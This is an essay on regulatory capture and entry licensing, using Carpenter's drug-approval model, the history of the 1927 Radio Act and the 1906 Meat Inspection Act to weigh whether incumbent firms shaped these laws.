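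Carpenter shows that even with a somewhat worse safety record than average, a familiar firm can get a drug approved sooner than an unknown firm, if the approval comes early enough. Delay also hurts a small company more, because it may have no other product to sell while it waits.

The other reason is that established firms often reach a new market first. In the model, the patients who press for approval are those with no treatment. Suppose each new drug for a disease cures 40% of the patients who take it. The first drug cures 40 of every 100 patients. The second can cure only 40% of the remaining 60, or 24, so the regulator has less reason to hurry. Even if the second drug cured 60% of those who took it, it would cure only 36 of the remaining patients. Ignoring any other drugs still in development, the regulator would approve this better drug more slowly than the first.

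The advantages of large firms and of arriving first look like capture, but familiarity and patients' demands could also explain them, and these explanations make some different predictions. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, most or all of it should disappear when researchers compare firms that have submitted the same number of products. The advantage of arriving first should depend on how well patients organize if their demands explain it, and on how well producers organize if capture does.

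In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), Carpenter and several colleagues used FDA drug reviews to test the advantage of entering first. They accept that capture can also produce this advantage. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter says his model fits the FDA's behavior far better than Stigler's theory does.

A significant weakness of the 2004 model is that firms do not choose what to submit. In Carpenter and Ting's later model, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, they do, and the results are less simple. The regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and reject good ones from small firms when trials are short, but the pattern reverses when trials are long.

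The 2004 model also doesn't prove that any real agency is neutral. Carpenter notes that political influence can magnify both advantages where large firms have it. A long review can bankrupt a startup even if the regulator is honest. An AI licensing agency could therefore protect incumbents without being captured, simply because it had examined their earlier models.

The model is a better defense of safety certification than of economic entry licenses. If an authority turns away an airline that everyone agrees is competent, it cannot say it needed more time to learn about the airline. The argument about unmet demand might still apply. Carpenter speculates that a transport regulator might approve the first route from Chicago to Peoria more readily than the second. But that would explain a preference for unserved routes better than a refusal to admit any new airlines.

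### Whether anyone can meet the standard

Wallach calls the book's definition "exceptionally demanding", and its editors nearly agree. Their best American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry, and even there they think proof of the industry's intent and action "remains elusive". People will always disagree about the public interest, and companies rarely write down that they intend to harm it. Under a standard this strict, almost any industry could escape a finding of capture, especially one careful enough to leave no records.

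Some of the book's contributors use looser tests, which find more capture but may also count ordinary persuasion as capture. Susan Webb Yackee studied rules that the Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where business participation was sustained and disproportionate and business consistently got its way. Wallach objects that she gives no account of the public interest, and that her data would look the same if business had had the better arguments.

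Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they say people currently make the opposite mistake far more often, finding capture where there is none. They also recognize that citizens and officials nearly always have to act on inconclusive evidence, and they ask scholars whose case lacks one of the three parts to be careful about what they have established. This seems reasonable, because a partial case can still be useful. If fares were too high and the regulator admitted no new airlines, that is a good reason to change the law, even if the airlines' intentions remain unknown.

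A legislature writing a new license needs even less proof. It can refuse to exempt incumbents' existing products because the exemption would make the license less safe and less fair. It doesn't have to prove that anyone asked for the exemption in bad faith.

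## The documentary record: broadcasters and the Radio Act of 1927

American broadcasters left a written record of what they wanted from a licensing law. Between 1922 and 1925 Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, called four national radio conferences, and the government printed many of their resolutions. At the last conference, the broadcasters' trade association asked for licenses that would depend on public need and take account of the stations already on the air. Fifteen months later Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission with the power to turn new stations away. Scholars agree on most of these facts but still argue about why Congress passed the act.

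### A license the government had to grant

Two stations that broadcast on the same wavelength in the same area can drown each other out. This was still a minor problem in 1912, when radio meant telegraphy between one operator and another. The Radio Act of that year told the secretary of commerce to license private operators, but in practice the license was closer to registration. Hazlett (1990) points out in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that it was free and gave its holder no exclusive frequency.

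Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, when Westinghouse put a station on the air in Pittsburgh to help sell its receivers. The country had 28 stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. The Commerce Department at first assigned them all the same wavelength, so neighboring stations had to take turns.

*Wanted* (Wilhelm, 1922) reports that Hoover remarked at the first conference, in early 1922, that the country was "unanimous in its desire for more regulation". His remark was about the country, so it doesn't show what broadcasters in particular wanted. The *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (Radio Service Bulletin, 1922) records that the conference asked Congress to give the secretary control over the establishment of all stations except amateur, experimental and government ones. The conference also wanted the secretary, after assigning every frequency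 in a region, to issue no more broadcasting licenses there until there was cause to revoke an existing one.

So the idea of closing a full region to newcomers was on paper five years before the Act, but broadcasters don't seem to have written it. The 13 invited members were mostly officials and engineers, and the report lists none of them as representing a broadcasting company. The members put stations that sold airtime last in priority, behind government, public and other private stations, and they wanted to ban direct advertising. An industry that controlled the conference is unlikely to have asked for either.

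Radio Broadcast (1922), a trade magazine, reported that the Westinghouse representative said at the conference that some limit on the number of stations might be necessary and that fifteen could probably cover the country. It also reported that some organized groups had arrived hoping for exclusive rights, worth millions of dollars, to whole bands of wavelengths, and that the conference had made them less enthusiastic.

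In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that Hoover could not refuse a license, although he could choose the station's wavelength and hours. He spread the stations over about 70 channels. When those filled up, he defied the ruling and stopped processing applications, as Hazlett describes. Newcomers could still buy an existing station, because the department let the license go with the equipment. Scarce licenses were therefore, in effect, being sold before any law limited the number of stations. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and in January 1926 the department told it that every frequency was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union testified that buying a station would cost the federation $250,000.

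### What the 1925 conference asked for

About 500 people attended the fourth conference in Washington in November 1925. In his opening address, printed in the Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926), Hoover counted 578 stations, 89 usable wavelengths and more than 175 pending applications. That was about 6.5 stations per wavelength, and granting every application would have raised it to about 8.5. Distant stations could share a wavelength, but stronger transmitters were making this harder. The number of stations able to use more than 500 watts had risen from two to 59 in a year.

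The remaining way to fit in more stations was to divide the hours further, which Hoover argued would hurt listeners. He said six good stations broadcasting full time would give a community as many hours of programs as 18 stations that each had a third of the time, and the programs would be better. He reasoned that a good station could cost $150,000 or more to build and often $100,000 a year to run, and that most of that cost was the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven. On those figures, six stations would cost $600,000 a year to run, and 18 would cost up to $1.8 million for the same number of hours.

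The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out who the 18 might be. A year earlier, in the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio* (1924), Hoover had counted 196 stations owned by makers or sellers of radio equipment, 85 by educational institutions and 35 by churches. A company that sold advertising or receivers had much more to lose from sharing a channel than a college that wanted two hours in the evening. Hoover thought that 578 independent stations, with no management running more than four, gave enough room for differing opinions.

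He also opposed giving existing stations their channels permanently, which he said would create a monopoly of each channel. He thought the federal government had to assign wavelengths and limit power. He treated the choice of who should use the channels as a separate matter, and wanted local communities to have a large say in it.

The conference's committees were more willing to protect the existing stations. The committee on operating regulations, whose members included David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), wanted the department to grant no more licenses until the number of stations had fallen substantially. It opposed any further division of hours and rejected Hoover's idea of regional committees. The licensing committee wanted to require a government permit to build a station. It also wanted to extend license terms from 90 days to five years and give existing holders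 preference at renewal. The committee on frequencies refused to widen the broadcasting band. The conference adopted all three committees' reports.

The National Association of Broadcasters made the plainest request. Paul Klugh read the association's resolutions into the record without asking the conference to vote on them. The association wanted the test for a license to be "convenience and necessity, combined with fitness and ability to serve", with due consideration for existing stations. Fitness is a matter for a safety certificate, but "convenience and necessity" describes an economic entry license, which the incumbents were publicly requesting.

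Some of the requests look less self-serving when read in full. The legislation committee wrote that "capital now invested must receive reasonable protection", but the only protection it proposed was a reasonable time for useful stations to adapt to the new rules. It also wanted a ban on monopoly and a right to appeal to the courts. The interference committee, which included the inventor Edwin Armstrong and several government and military men, also asked for a halt to new licenses pending legislation.

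Hazlett makes the industry sound more united than the proceedings do. He says the broadcasters passed a resolution giving Hoover unlimited discretion. A man from a Georgia station proposed it, but the whole conference agreed to it, including listeners' groups, amateurs, manufacturers and officials.

The licensing committee even recommended that broadcasters pay a fee of $25 to $5,000 a year, reasoning that a long license in a closed market would be worth as much as a franchise. This counts against the view that the conference simply wanted free rents, though the fee was small. In September 1926 RCA bought a New York station for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the channel. At a 5% return, $800,000 would yield about $40,000 a year, eight times the highest recommended fee.

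### From Zenith to the Radio Act

In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois took away most of the authority Hoover had left. The Zenith Radio Corporation had deliberately broadcast on a wavelength the department had not assigned it. The court held that the 1912 Act gave the secretary no power to stop it, which contradicted the 1923 ruling on wavelengths and hours. Hoover asked the attorney general's office for an opinion instead of appealing, and on July 8 the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with the Illinois court. The secretary still had to license anyone who applied, and a licensed station could now choose its own wavelength, power and hours.

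By December, according to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes, some 75 new stations had started up and about as many had changed wavelength. Listeners heard squeals, whistles and jumbled words.

Hoover did very little about the confusion. He had held a conference every year since 1922 but held none in 1926, and a writer at the time reported that he refused to organize a voluntary scheme although nearly all the broadcasters urged him to. Hazlett concludes that Hoover let the confusion continue because it would force Congress to act. That is plausible, since Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, but he may also have been tired of bluffing after two courts told him he was exceeding his powers. The broadcasters who urged a voluntary scheme still wanted a law, which by Hazlett's account the industry pursued before, during and after the confusion.

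Meanwhile a state court found another remedy. The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, had built an audience in Chicago at 990 kilocycles, and it sued after another local station moved close to that frequency that September. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the newcomer argued that a gap of 40 kilocycles was enough and that any remaining noise was the fault of listeners' cheap receivers. Judge Francis Wilson disagreed, and in November he ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from WGN until the final hearing.

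No American court had recognized such a right before, so Wilson reasoned by analogy. The law already protected a trade name that a business had made known to the public, although nobody owns the words themselves, and it recognized rights in the use of a stream. WGN had spent money and years teaching listeners where to find it, and Wilson held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". A station could therefore acquire a channel by being the first to use it, much as a homesteader acquired land.

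This was a preliminary order from one county court, and a higher court might have overturned it. Rather than rely on that, both houses of Congress passed a resolution in December that denied any private right to a wavelength and required broadcasters to sign a waiver. President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on February 23, 1927. It set up a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each of five regions, who would grant a license if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." The broadcasters had asked for very similar words in 1925. They had also wanted the secretary of commerce to be in charge, but they did not get that.

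### What the commission did with its power

The new commission ended the worst of the interference by ordering stations back to the wavelengths that the Commerce Department had given them before the Zenith ruling. This was quick and sensible, but also a kind of grandfather clause. In April 1927 the commission declined to widen the broadcasting band. That July, by Hazlett's account, it failed to renew the licenses of 83 stations. It later openly stated the principle that, between two stations with otherwise equal claims, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better right.

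The industry had hoped the commission would go further. In the spring of 1927, one trade journal called for eliminating about 400 stations, over half the total. The commission more often cut a station's hours or power than closed it, but those cuts could be enough to force a small station to close.

In 1928 Congress required the commission to distribute licenses fairly among the five regions, after complaints that the South had too few. That August the commission responded with General Order 40, which rearranged the whole band and reserved 40 frequencies, eight for each region, as clear channels. Only one station in the country broadcast on each clear channel at night, so that distant listeners could hear it. Hazlett reports that the commission raised the power limit for some large broadcasters from 5,000 to 50,000 watts, and that these were generally affiliates of the networks, which supplied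 the same programs to many stations. Half a century later Rosen (1980), in *The Modern Stentors*, still described an industry dominated by a few networks and their affiliates.

Nearly all educational stations got part-time assignments, and their number fell by 56%, from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. Their share of all stations fell from about 13% to about 7%, which implies that the total number of stations fell by only about a fifth, from roughly 750 to 610.

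The commission was probably not the only cause. The Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924, yet Hoover counted only 85 educational institutions with stations that October, so many colleges seem to have given up while licenses were still fairly easy to get. The Depression also began in the middle of the period. But the commission restricted some colleges to hours when few people were listening, which gave them less reason to keep paying for a transmitter.

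### Stopping interference without giving channels away

None of this followed from physics. Stations on the same channel in the same area do interfere, so somebody has to have the right to exclude the others. That leaves open who should get the channel, what they should pay for it, and whether an official should judge their programs. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, shows that the United States has at different times answered these questions in four ways:

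| Method | Period | Who gets the channel | What the first holder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior use | 1912–27 | Whoever used it first | Nothing |
| Comparative hearing | From 1927 | The applicant that officials think will best serve the public | No money, but a commitment to serve the public interest |
| Lottery | 1984–89, for cellular telephones | Whoever wins the draw | Nothing |
| Auction | From 1994, for most services other than broadcasting | The highest bidder | The winning bid |

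All four methods can prevent interference, but they differ in who gets the rent and in how much power officials have over the license holder. The lotteries drew nearly 400,000 applications for about 1,400 cellular licenses because the licenses were valuable and applying cost little. In July 1994, the first auction raised $617 million for ten licenses in five days. For comparison, Hazlett estimates that free television licenses were costing the public nearly $1 billion a year in 1975, measured in 1985 dollars.

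Congress heard proposals to charge broadcasters almost from the start. Hazlett lists attempts from 1927 onward, including a fee schedule the commission drew up in 1929, a fee bill that passed the House in 1932, and many later proposals. The licensing committee at Hoover's conference had already raised the idea in 1925. When Congress allowed auctions in 1993, it excluded ordinary radio and television.

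The number of channels was also partly a choice. The 1925 conference could have raised the upper limit of the band from 1,500 to 2,000 kilocycles. With the 10-kilocycle spacing that its interference committee thought safe, this would have added about 50 channels to the existing 89. The frequency committee said the relief would be relatively slight, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of more than half. Its better reasons were that amateurs were using those frequencies and most receivers could not pick them up.

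Hazlett has a good answer to the point about receivers. If the government moved the surplus stations to the new frequencies, a listener with an old set would lose them, but he would also lose them if the government closed them down, and after a move he could get them back by buying a better set. The argument doesn't help the amateurs, who would have had to give up their band. It does suggest that concern for listeners was a weak reason to keep the broadcast band narrow, and existing stations stood to gain from that limit.

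### Mistake, bargain or fear of monopoly

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the case for regulating radio rested on a "misunderstanding of the nature of the problem" (quoted in Moss and Fein, *Radio Regulation Revisited*, 2003). Officials said that the government had to license radio because frequencies were scarce. Coase replied that nearly everything is scarce. People can't grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land at once, for example, and we deal with this by letting them own and sell land.

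This argument holds up well as economics, and it helped to bring about the auctions, but it is wrong as history. At Senate hearings in January 1926, the Commerce Department's solicitor explained how stations changed hands with their wavelengths, and how two stations in Washington had divided a shared channel by agreement. Senator Robert Howell had a bill to make broadcasters disclaim any vested right, because he expected them to claim one. Hoover recalled in his memoirs that many radio men had insisted on permanent private ownership of their channels. These officials understood private ownership as an alternative and rejected it. They seem to have discussed a public auction much less. By the time Congress took an interest, stations already occupied the channels, and selling those channels to someone else would have looked like confiscation.

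Hazlett explains the outcome as a bargain between the main parties. The large broadcasters got free channels and protection from newcomers. Politicians got influence over a powerful medium, which they would have lost if *Oak Leaves* had become the general rule. The bargain explains why the government gave away valuable channels but kept control over them. It also explains why the band was kept narrow, which interference or simple error doesn't explain very well.

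Congress had two bills before it, and the large broadcasters' choice between them provides some direct evidence of what they preferred. Both bills would have controlled interference. Representative Wallace White's bill gave the licensing power to the secretary of commerce, while Senator Clarence Dill's gave it to an independent commission and, after an amendment, offered educational stations special protection from commercial rivals. RCA and the National Association of Broadcasters backed White's. They may simply have trusted Hoover, who knew the industry and had run things competently, but White's bill also did less for their weaker competitors.

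Dill's version largely prevailed, so the broadcasters did not dictate the law. Hazlett presents *Oak Leaves* as the shock that made Congress act, but the economist Charlotte Twight, whom Moss and Fein cite, objects that Congress was already moving toward a law months before the decision. Howell's bill supports her, since it came ten months before the decision. This weakens Hazlett's account of the trigger more than his account of the motive, because politicians could have wanted to keep control of the channels all along.

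Moss and Fein think that most members of Congress were afraid of a trust buying up the radio stations. If a trust bought every newspaper, rivals could still start new ones, but a trust that bought the radio stations would leave no channels for anyone who disagreed with it. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas made this argument on the House floor in 1926, and warned that American politics would be largely at the mercy of whoever ran the stations. In the Senate hearings, James Couzens of Michigan kept asking what would stop one company from buying every station in Chicago. Moss and Fein object to a market in channels for much the same reason as a market in votes, since both would go to the people willing to pay most.

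The Act partly supports them. It barred monopoly in radio communication and joint control of radio and wire systems, and it barred foreigners from holding licenses. The ban on foreign licensees is hard to reconcile with Hazlett's account, because a station is worth less if foreigners cannot bid for it, and a Congress that only wanted to enrich the incumbents had no reason to include it.

But if Congress and the commission feared too few voices, they should have wanted more channels, and they kept the band as it was. Congress could also have let people own channels and limited how many any one company could hold. Moss and Fein admit that lawmakers never fully explained why antitrust law would not have been enough. They also accept that the commission favored commercial stations over religious and ideological ones from the beginning. They suggest that regulators may have thought bland national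 networks unlikely to abuse their power over political speech. That may be right, but favoring national networks seems inconsistent with a law meant to prevent concentration.

Couzens's words fit both accounts. He told the solicitor that the government should not create a "franchise value" for the privilege of broadcasting. Moss and Fein read this as resistance to private control of a public resource. Hazlett argues that Couzens was upset because private owners were collecting rents that Congress could have distributed.

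The two sides are partly describing different people. Moss and Fein rely mainly on what members of Congress said before the Act, and there is little reason to think so many of them were pretending. Hazlett's best evidence concerns what the broadcasters asked for and what the commission later did. Congress could have sincerely feared a radio trust and still have written a standard vague enough to let the commission favor the biggest stations. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the 1925 resolutions are unusually good evidence of intent, but they don't show how much of the outcome the broadcasters caused, since Hoover and the engineers also wanted to limit the number of stations.

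The small independent broadcasters had no part in any bargain. They opposed both the White and Dill bills because they expected a licensing authority to give them the worst wavelengths and hours, which is generally what happened.

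## The documentary record: meatpackers, the 1906 Meat Inspection Act and Kolko's thesis

Small meatpackers, like the small broadcasters, complained that a federal law favored their biggest competitors. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 required federal inspection of meat sold across state lines or abroad, and historians long described it as a public victory over the big Chicago packers. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that those packers had been "warm friends of regulation".

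Kolko's book covers federal regulation of business from 1900 to 1916. He thought that big companies had wanted Washington to intervene because they had failed to become monopolies, whereas most historians thought it had intervened because monopolies were taking over the economy. The companies had merged with one another, but new competitors kept appearing, and many executives decided that only the federal government could steady their markets. Kolko called the result "political capitalism", in which companies use politics to make business stable, predictable and safe from hostile voters. A mild federal law could also protect them from harsher state laws.

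Kolko was a socialist, but free-market writers praised him for decades, as Robert Bradley and Roger Donway recall in an article for Econlib. He gave more weight to whether businesses had advocated a law than to whether it later helped them. For meatpacking, there is much better evidence of what the packers said than of what they gained.

### Foreign buyers and the law of 1891

Kolko traced federal meat inspection to the export trade. By 1883 Italy, France and Germany had banned or restricted American pork because of diseases such as trichinosis, which is caused by a parasitic worm in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). The large Chicago packers, chiefly Armour, Swift and Morris, had the most to lose. Critics called them the Beef Trust, but they had plenty of competition at home. Starting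 a packing business took little capital, and the number of slaughtering and packing establishments in the country grew from 872 in 1879 to 1,367 in 1889.

A government certificate might persuade foreign governments to lift the bans. In August 1890 Congress provided for the inspection of meat for export. Farrington (1908), an official of the Bureau of Animal Industry, which ran federal inspection, later called this "a commercial rather than a sanitary measure" in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*. The 1890 inspection did not cover live animals at slaughter, so the bans stayed. In March 1891 Congress required inspectors to examine animals for the export trade before and after slaughter, and made inspection available for meat going to other states, all at taxpayers' expense. By the end of 1892 Germany, France, Italy and three other countries had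 lifted their bans on American pork.

The packers clearly wanted this certificate, but they did not dictate the legislation. Newman agrees with Kolko that inspection became a favor to the big packers, but finds that they mostly reacted to other people's bills. In 1884 Nelson Morris and the Chicago Live Stock Exchange opposed the creation of the Bureau of Animal Industry. The packers' lobbyist asked instead for voluntary inspection of exports, at the packers' expense. In 1890 another lobbyist, working for Armour, persuaded Congress to let inspectors work at the Chicago plants. The first draft of the bill had required inspection at the port.

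Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, gives the packers' rivals a much larger role. Refrigerated railroad cars had made it cheaper to slaughter cattle in Chicago and ship the beef east than to ship live animals, which were about half waste by weight. Local slaughterhouses in the East were losing customers, and farmers feared that a few big buyers would hold down cattle prices. Libecap closely links the 1891 inspection law to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 because both responded to these groups' fears of the Chicago packers. According to the account of this argument in Law (2024), *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, local slaughterhouses wanted inspection to support their claim that Chicago beef was unwholesome, while cattle raisers wanted it to show that their animals were healthy.

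The local butchers also tried to use inspection to exclude a competitor. In 1889, by Newman's account, they lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see out-of-state animals alive. A side of beef from Chicago could not meet that requirement, however clean it was. Armour challenged the policy in court. This supports Kolko's general point that big companies had reason to fear the states, but it also shows that small firms made the most obvious attempt to shut out a rival, and that their target was the Beef Trust.

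Scholars disagree about how much disease there was to control. Libecap, quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, found "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time of the 1891 law, but Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, describe bovine tuberculosis as a serious and growing threat to people by 1900. Libecap also argued that the big packers had too much invested to risk selling diseased meat. But Newman, who generally defends the quality of the packers' meat, reports that in the 1890s they secretly sold condemned meat to Americans until Congress introduced penalties in 1895, so their investments were evidently not enough to stop them.

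### What Sinclair and the investigators reported

Upton Sinclair, a young socialist, spent seven weeks around the Chicago stockyards in late 1904. His novel *The Jungle* came out as a book in February 1906. He wanted readers to care about the workers, but the meat disturbed them more. In a passage that Touro Pressbooks reprints, Sinclair wrote that the packers themselves had requested the federal inspectors, whose job was to certify that diseased meat stayed within the state. Kolko's point about the origins of inspection was therefore already in the book that had supposedly defeated the packers.

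Meat sales fell, and President Theodore Roosevelt wanted Sinclair's charges checked. The Agriculture Department's investigators accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation, but they were also defending their department's inspectors. Roosevelt sent two outsiders, Commissioner of Labor Charles Neill and the lawyer James Reynolds, who spent two and a half weeks in Chicago.

Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, reported that inspectors examined carcasses carefully after slaughter and that workers handled them fairly cleanly as far as the cooling room. Most of the problems came later, when workers turned the meat into sausages and canned goods. They shoveled scraps off dirty floors and often had nowhere to wash their hands after using the toilet. In one plant, a heap of scraps meant for "potted ham" contained pigskin and bits of rope. In two others, workers were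 washing the labels off old cans, including one batch more than two years old, and heating the contents before relabeling them.

The inspectors had no authority over any of this because the law covered only the health of the animal at slaughter. The cans' contents were still labeled as having passed inspection under the Act of 1891, so customers were relying on a government guarantee that did not exist.

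Kolko dismisses much of the report because Neill and Reynolds knew nothing about canning and, he says, often mistook the unavoidable horrors of slaughter for dirt. That may explain some of their disgust, but they praised much of the work on the killing floor, and recognizing a new label on a two-year-old can requires no experience of a slaughterhouse. The Houston Post (1906) reported that, on the evening Roosevelt sent the report to Congress, eight Chicago packers denied its charges and said that rigid inspection had long been their policy.

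### What the packers fought for in the House

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana had already drafted a much stronger bill. It extended inspection to processed meat, made inspection compulsory for interstate trade and let the secretary of agriculture set sanitary rules. It also required packers to pay for the inspectors and put dates on their cans. The Senate passed it without opposition on May 25, as an amendment to the Agriculture Department's budget.

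Kolko writes that the big packers immediately favored the amendment, apart from its cost and the dates. They had friends on the House Committee on Agriculture, whose chairman, James Wadsworth, was a wealthy rancher. According to Newman, Wadsworth and the Chicago congressman William Lorimer worked on a substitute bill with Louis Swift and Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co. Wilson then told the committee that the packers had always favored more inspection and that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them".

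Roosevelt wanted to fund inspection with a fee on each animal, which he promised would never exceed 8 cents. He reasoned that if inspection depended on an annual appropriation, Congress could defeat the law by cutting the money once the public had lost interest. The actual cost was lower, at about 4 cents per animal based on Farrington's figures. The government spent about $2.16 million in the first fiscal year under the act, and inspectors covered roughly 53 million animals in 1907.

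The packers won this point when Congress authorized $3 million a year from the Treasury's general fund (U.S. Code, *Authorization of appropriations*). Inspection had never received more than $800,000. The new appropriation was permanent, which met part of Roosevelt's objection, but taxpayers were still paying for a certificate that helped packers sell their meat.

The packers also defeated the proposal to require dates on cans. Neill and Reynolds, who had just caught two plants disguising the age of their stock, had recommended dated labels and a criminal penalty for altering them. The packers argued that customers would refuse perfectly good food in older cans. Some probably would have, but without a date, customers could not tell how old a can was.

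Kolko describes the final dispute as being about cost and dates, but Roosevelt was also worried about the government's power to enforce the law. In a May 31 letter to James Wolcott Wadsworth, Roosevelt (1906) called each of the House changes harmful and all of them together ruinous. On June 15 he objected especially to a clause that would have required the secretary of agriculture to get a judge to back up his decisions. He thought the clause showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration". A packer with good lawyers could have used it to delay almost any order. Companies did take disputes under the finished act to court, and one case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Pittsburgh Melting Co. v. Totten* (1918) that oleo oil, a beef fat used in margarine, needed inspection too.

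The House refused to yield on cost or dates, Beveridge conceded, and Roosevelt signed the act on June 30. Kolko argues that it could not have passed so easily if the packers had really opposed it. But the Senate voted before the House committee heard the packers, and the final act left out the two terms they had most openly opposed. Their support for the final act is weak evidence that they would have accepted Beveridge's version.

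The main historical objection to Kolko is that a company may endorse a bill it did not originally want, because it expects some law to pass and hopes to remove the worst parts. Newman thinks this describes 1906, and finds that the packers never lobbied for a cartel enforced by the government. Wadsworth told Roosevelt that the packers' "life" depended on a rigid law. That would have been true in June, after months of bad publicity, even if they had been content with the old law in January.

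Other critics distrust Kolko's handling of evidence. Bradley and Donway warn historians to be "extremely wary of quoting Kolko" (quoted in Econlib, 2015). Writing for the Independent Institute, they give an example in which he made the railroad executive James J. Hill appear to praise the old trusts, when Hill was explaining why people disliked them. That example is not about meat, and Newman's research confirms much of what Kolko says about the packers' interest in inspection. The weakness of his meat chapter is more in what he infers from the packers' statements than in how he quotes them.

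Still, the packers expected to benefit. George Perkins wrote to his partner J. P. Morgan that the act would give the packers a government certificate they could use all over the world. That August, when the secretary of agriculture promised them the most severe inspection on earth, the minutes recorded "loud applause".

### The burden on small packers

Wilson's testimony contains better evidence that the big packers wanted to burden their rivals. In a passage that Newman quotes, he complained that small packers without inspectors had no losses from condemned animals, which gave them "a tremendous advantage". Federal inspectors already covered 73% of the large packers' slaughter by 1904, so extending the law would cost their smaller competitors more than it cost them.

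An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to judge. Two packers each buy 100 hogs at $10, and three hogs in each lot are diseased. The inspected packer can sell only 97, so each hog he sells has cost him $10.31. The uninspected packer sells all 100, which saves him 31 cents a hog. If the law covers both packers, the same rule rids the first of a cheaper rival and keeps the public from eating three diseased hogs.

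Some butchers did have this advantage. Farrington describes an uninspected slaughterhouse in an eastern city, where a butcher explained that others slaughtered their animals there because federal inspectors would condemn sick cattle. In Indiana, the state board of health visited 327 slaughterhouses without federal inspection and found that only 23 met its sanitary standards. Farrington worked for the bureau and wanted more inspection, but the Indiana figures came from the state.

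Other burdens had less to do with disease. Newman cites a packer who complained in 1910 that small firms had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machinery for different products. The department could also decide that a plant was too small to justify an inspector, which shut the plant out of interstate trade. The free inspection that the packers had won may have hurt small firms, because a fixed budget gave the department a reason to ration inspectors. A fee on each animal would have brought in more money as more plants applied.

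The act did not limit the number of packers, and officials did not consider whether the country needed another one. Anyone who wanted to sell meat across state lines could apply, and the bureau sent an inspector to the plant. Inspection began once the owner had made any necessary alterations or given firm assurances that he would. Farmers and retail butchers were exempt, and the law did not cover meat that stayed within a state. Farrington estimated that in 1907 local butchers killed about 26 million animals without federal inspection.

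The available figures on what happened to the industry seem to conflict:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing companies of all kinds | 1,080 (1899) | About 1,640 (1909) | Newman for 1899; growth rate from Kolko |
| Plants with federal inspection | 163 (fiscal 1906) | 708 (fiscal 1907) | Farrington |
| Packers in interstate trade | 923 (1906) | 300 (1910) | Newman |
| Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter | 60% (1908) | 69% (1919) | Newman |

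The fall from 923 interstate packers to 300 is the strongest evidence that the act drove out small firms. Some of them may have survived by selling only in their own states, which would explain how the total could grow. The figure of 300 packers in 1910 is harder to reconcile with the 708 plants inspected three years earlier. One company could own several plants, and some plants may have closed, but the two counts may also be based on different definitions of a packer. The number of interstate packers may therefore have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

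Kolko uses the 52% increase in the total between 1899 and 1909 to explain why J. Ogden Armour was worried about small competitors in March 1906. But the last three of those years came after Armour wrote, and the new law was in force for most of that time. If the law was meant to suppress small packers, it had not stopped their numbers from growing over the decade.

The big packers' later success is also hard to credit to inspection. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to over 9% in 1910, but 1906 was the year *The Jungle* frightened its customers. The Chicago packers' share rose between 1908 and 1919, but that period includes the First World War, when foreign demand for American meat was enormous. The export boom that Perkins expected did not happen before the war. By Newman's figures, meat exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914. He blames *The Jungle*,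 though Americans were also eating more of their own beef and foreign competitors were selling beef more cheaply.

### Whether the public gained as well

Law argues that inspection may have helped large packers by raising small packers' costs and protecting the large packers' reputations, but that the public could also have benefited if inspection made the meat market work better. Customers could not tell whether a sausage came from a sick animal, and Law thinks neither the packers' reputations nor the courts of the time protected customers well.

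The best measurements of the benefit concern a different part of the bureau's work, the elimination of Texas fever, a cattle disease spread by ticks. Law reports Olmstead and Rhode's estimate that the benefits were between 9 and 20 times the cost. This shows that the bureau could be very useful, but Texas fever did not endanger people and the gain came from controlling disease in herds, so the estimate does not show whether inspecting meat in Chicago was worth the money.

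Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but thinks consumers paid too much for it. He argues that cooking already killed most germs and parasites, and that home freezers and slaughterhouses closer to the farms would later have reduced the danger without a law. He cites an industry estimate that the act added 3 to 5 cents a pound to the price of meat. For a hog that yields 150 pounds, that would be $4.50 to $7.50. Inspection cost only about 4 cents a hog, so nearly all the increase would have to come from condemned animals and rebuilt plants. The packers also had a good reason to blame the law, because customers were complaining about prices.

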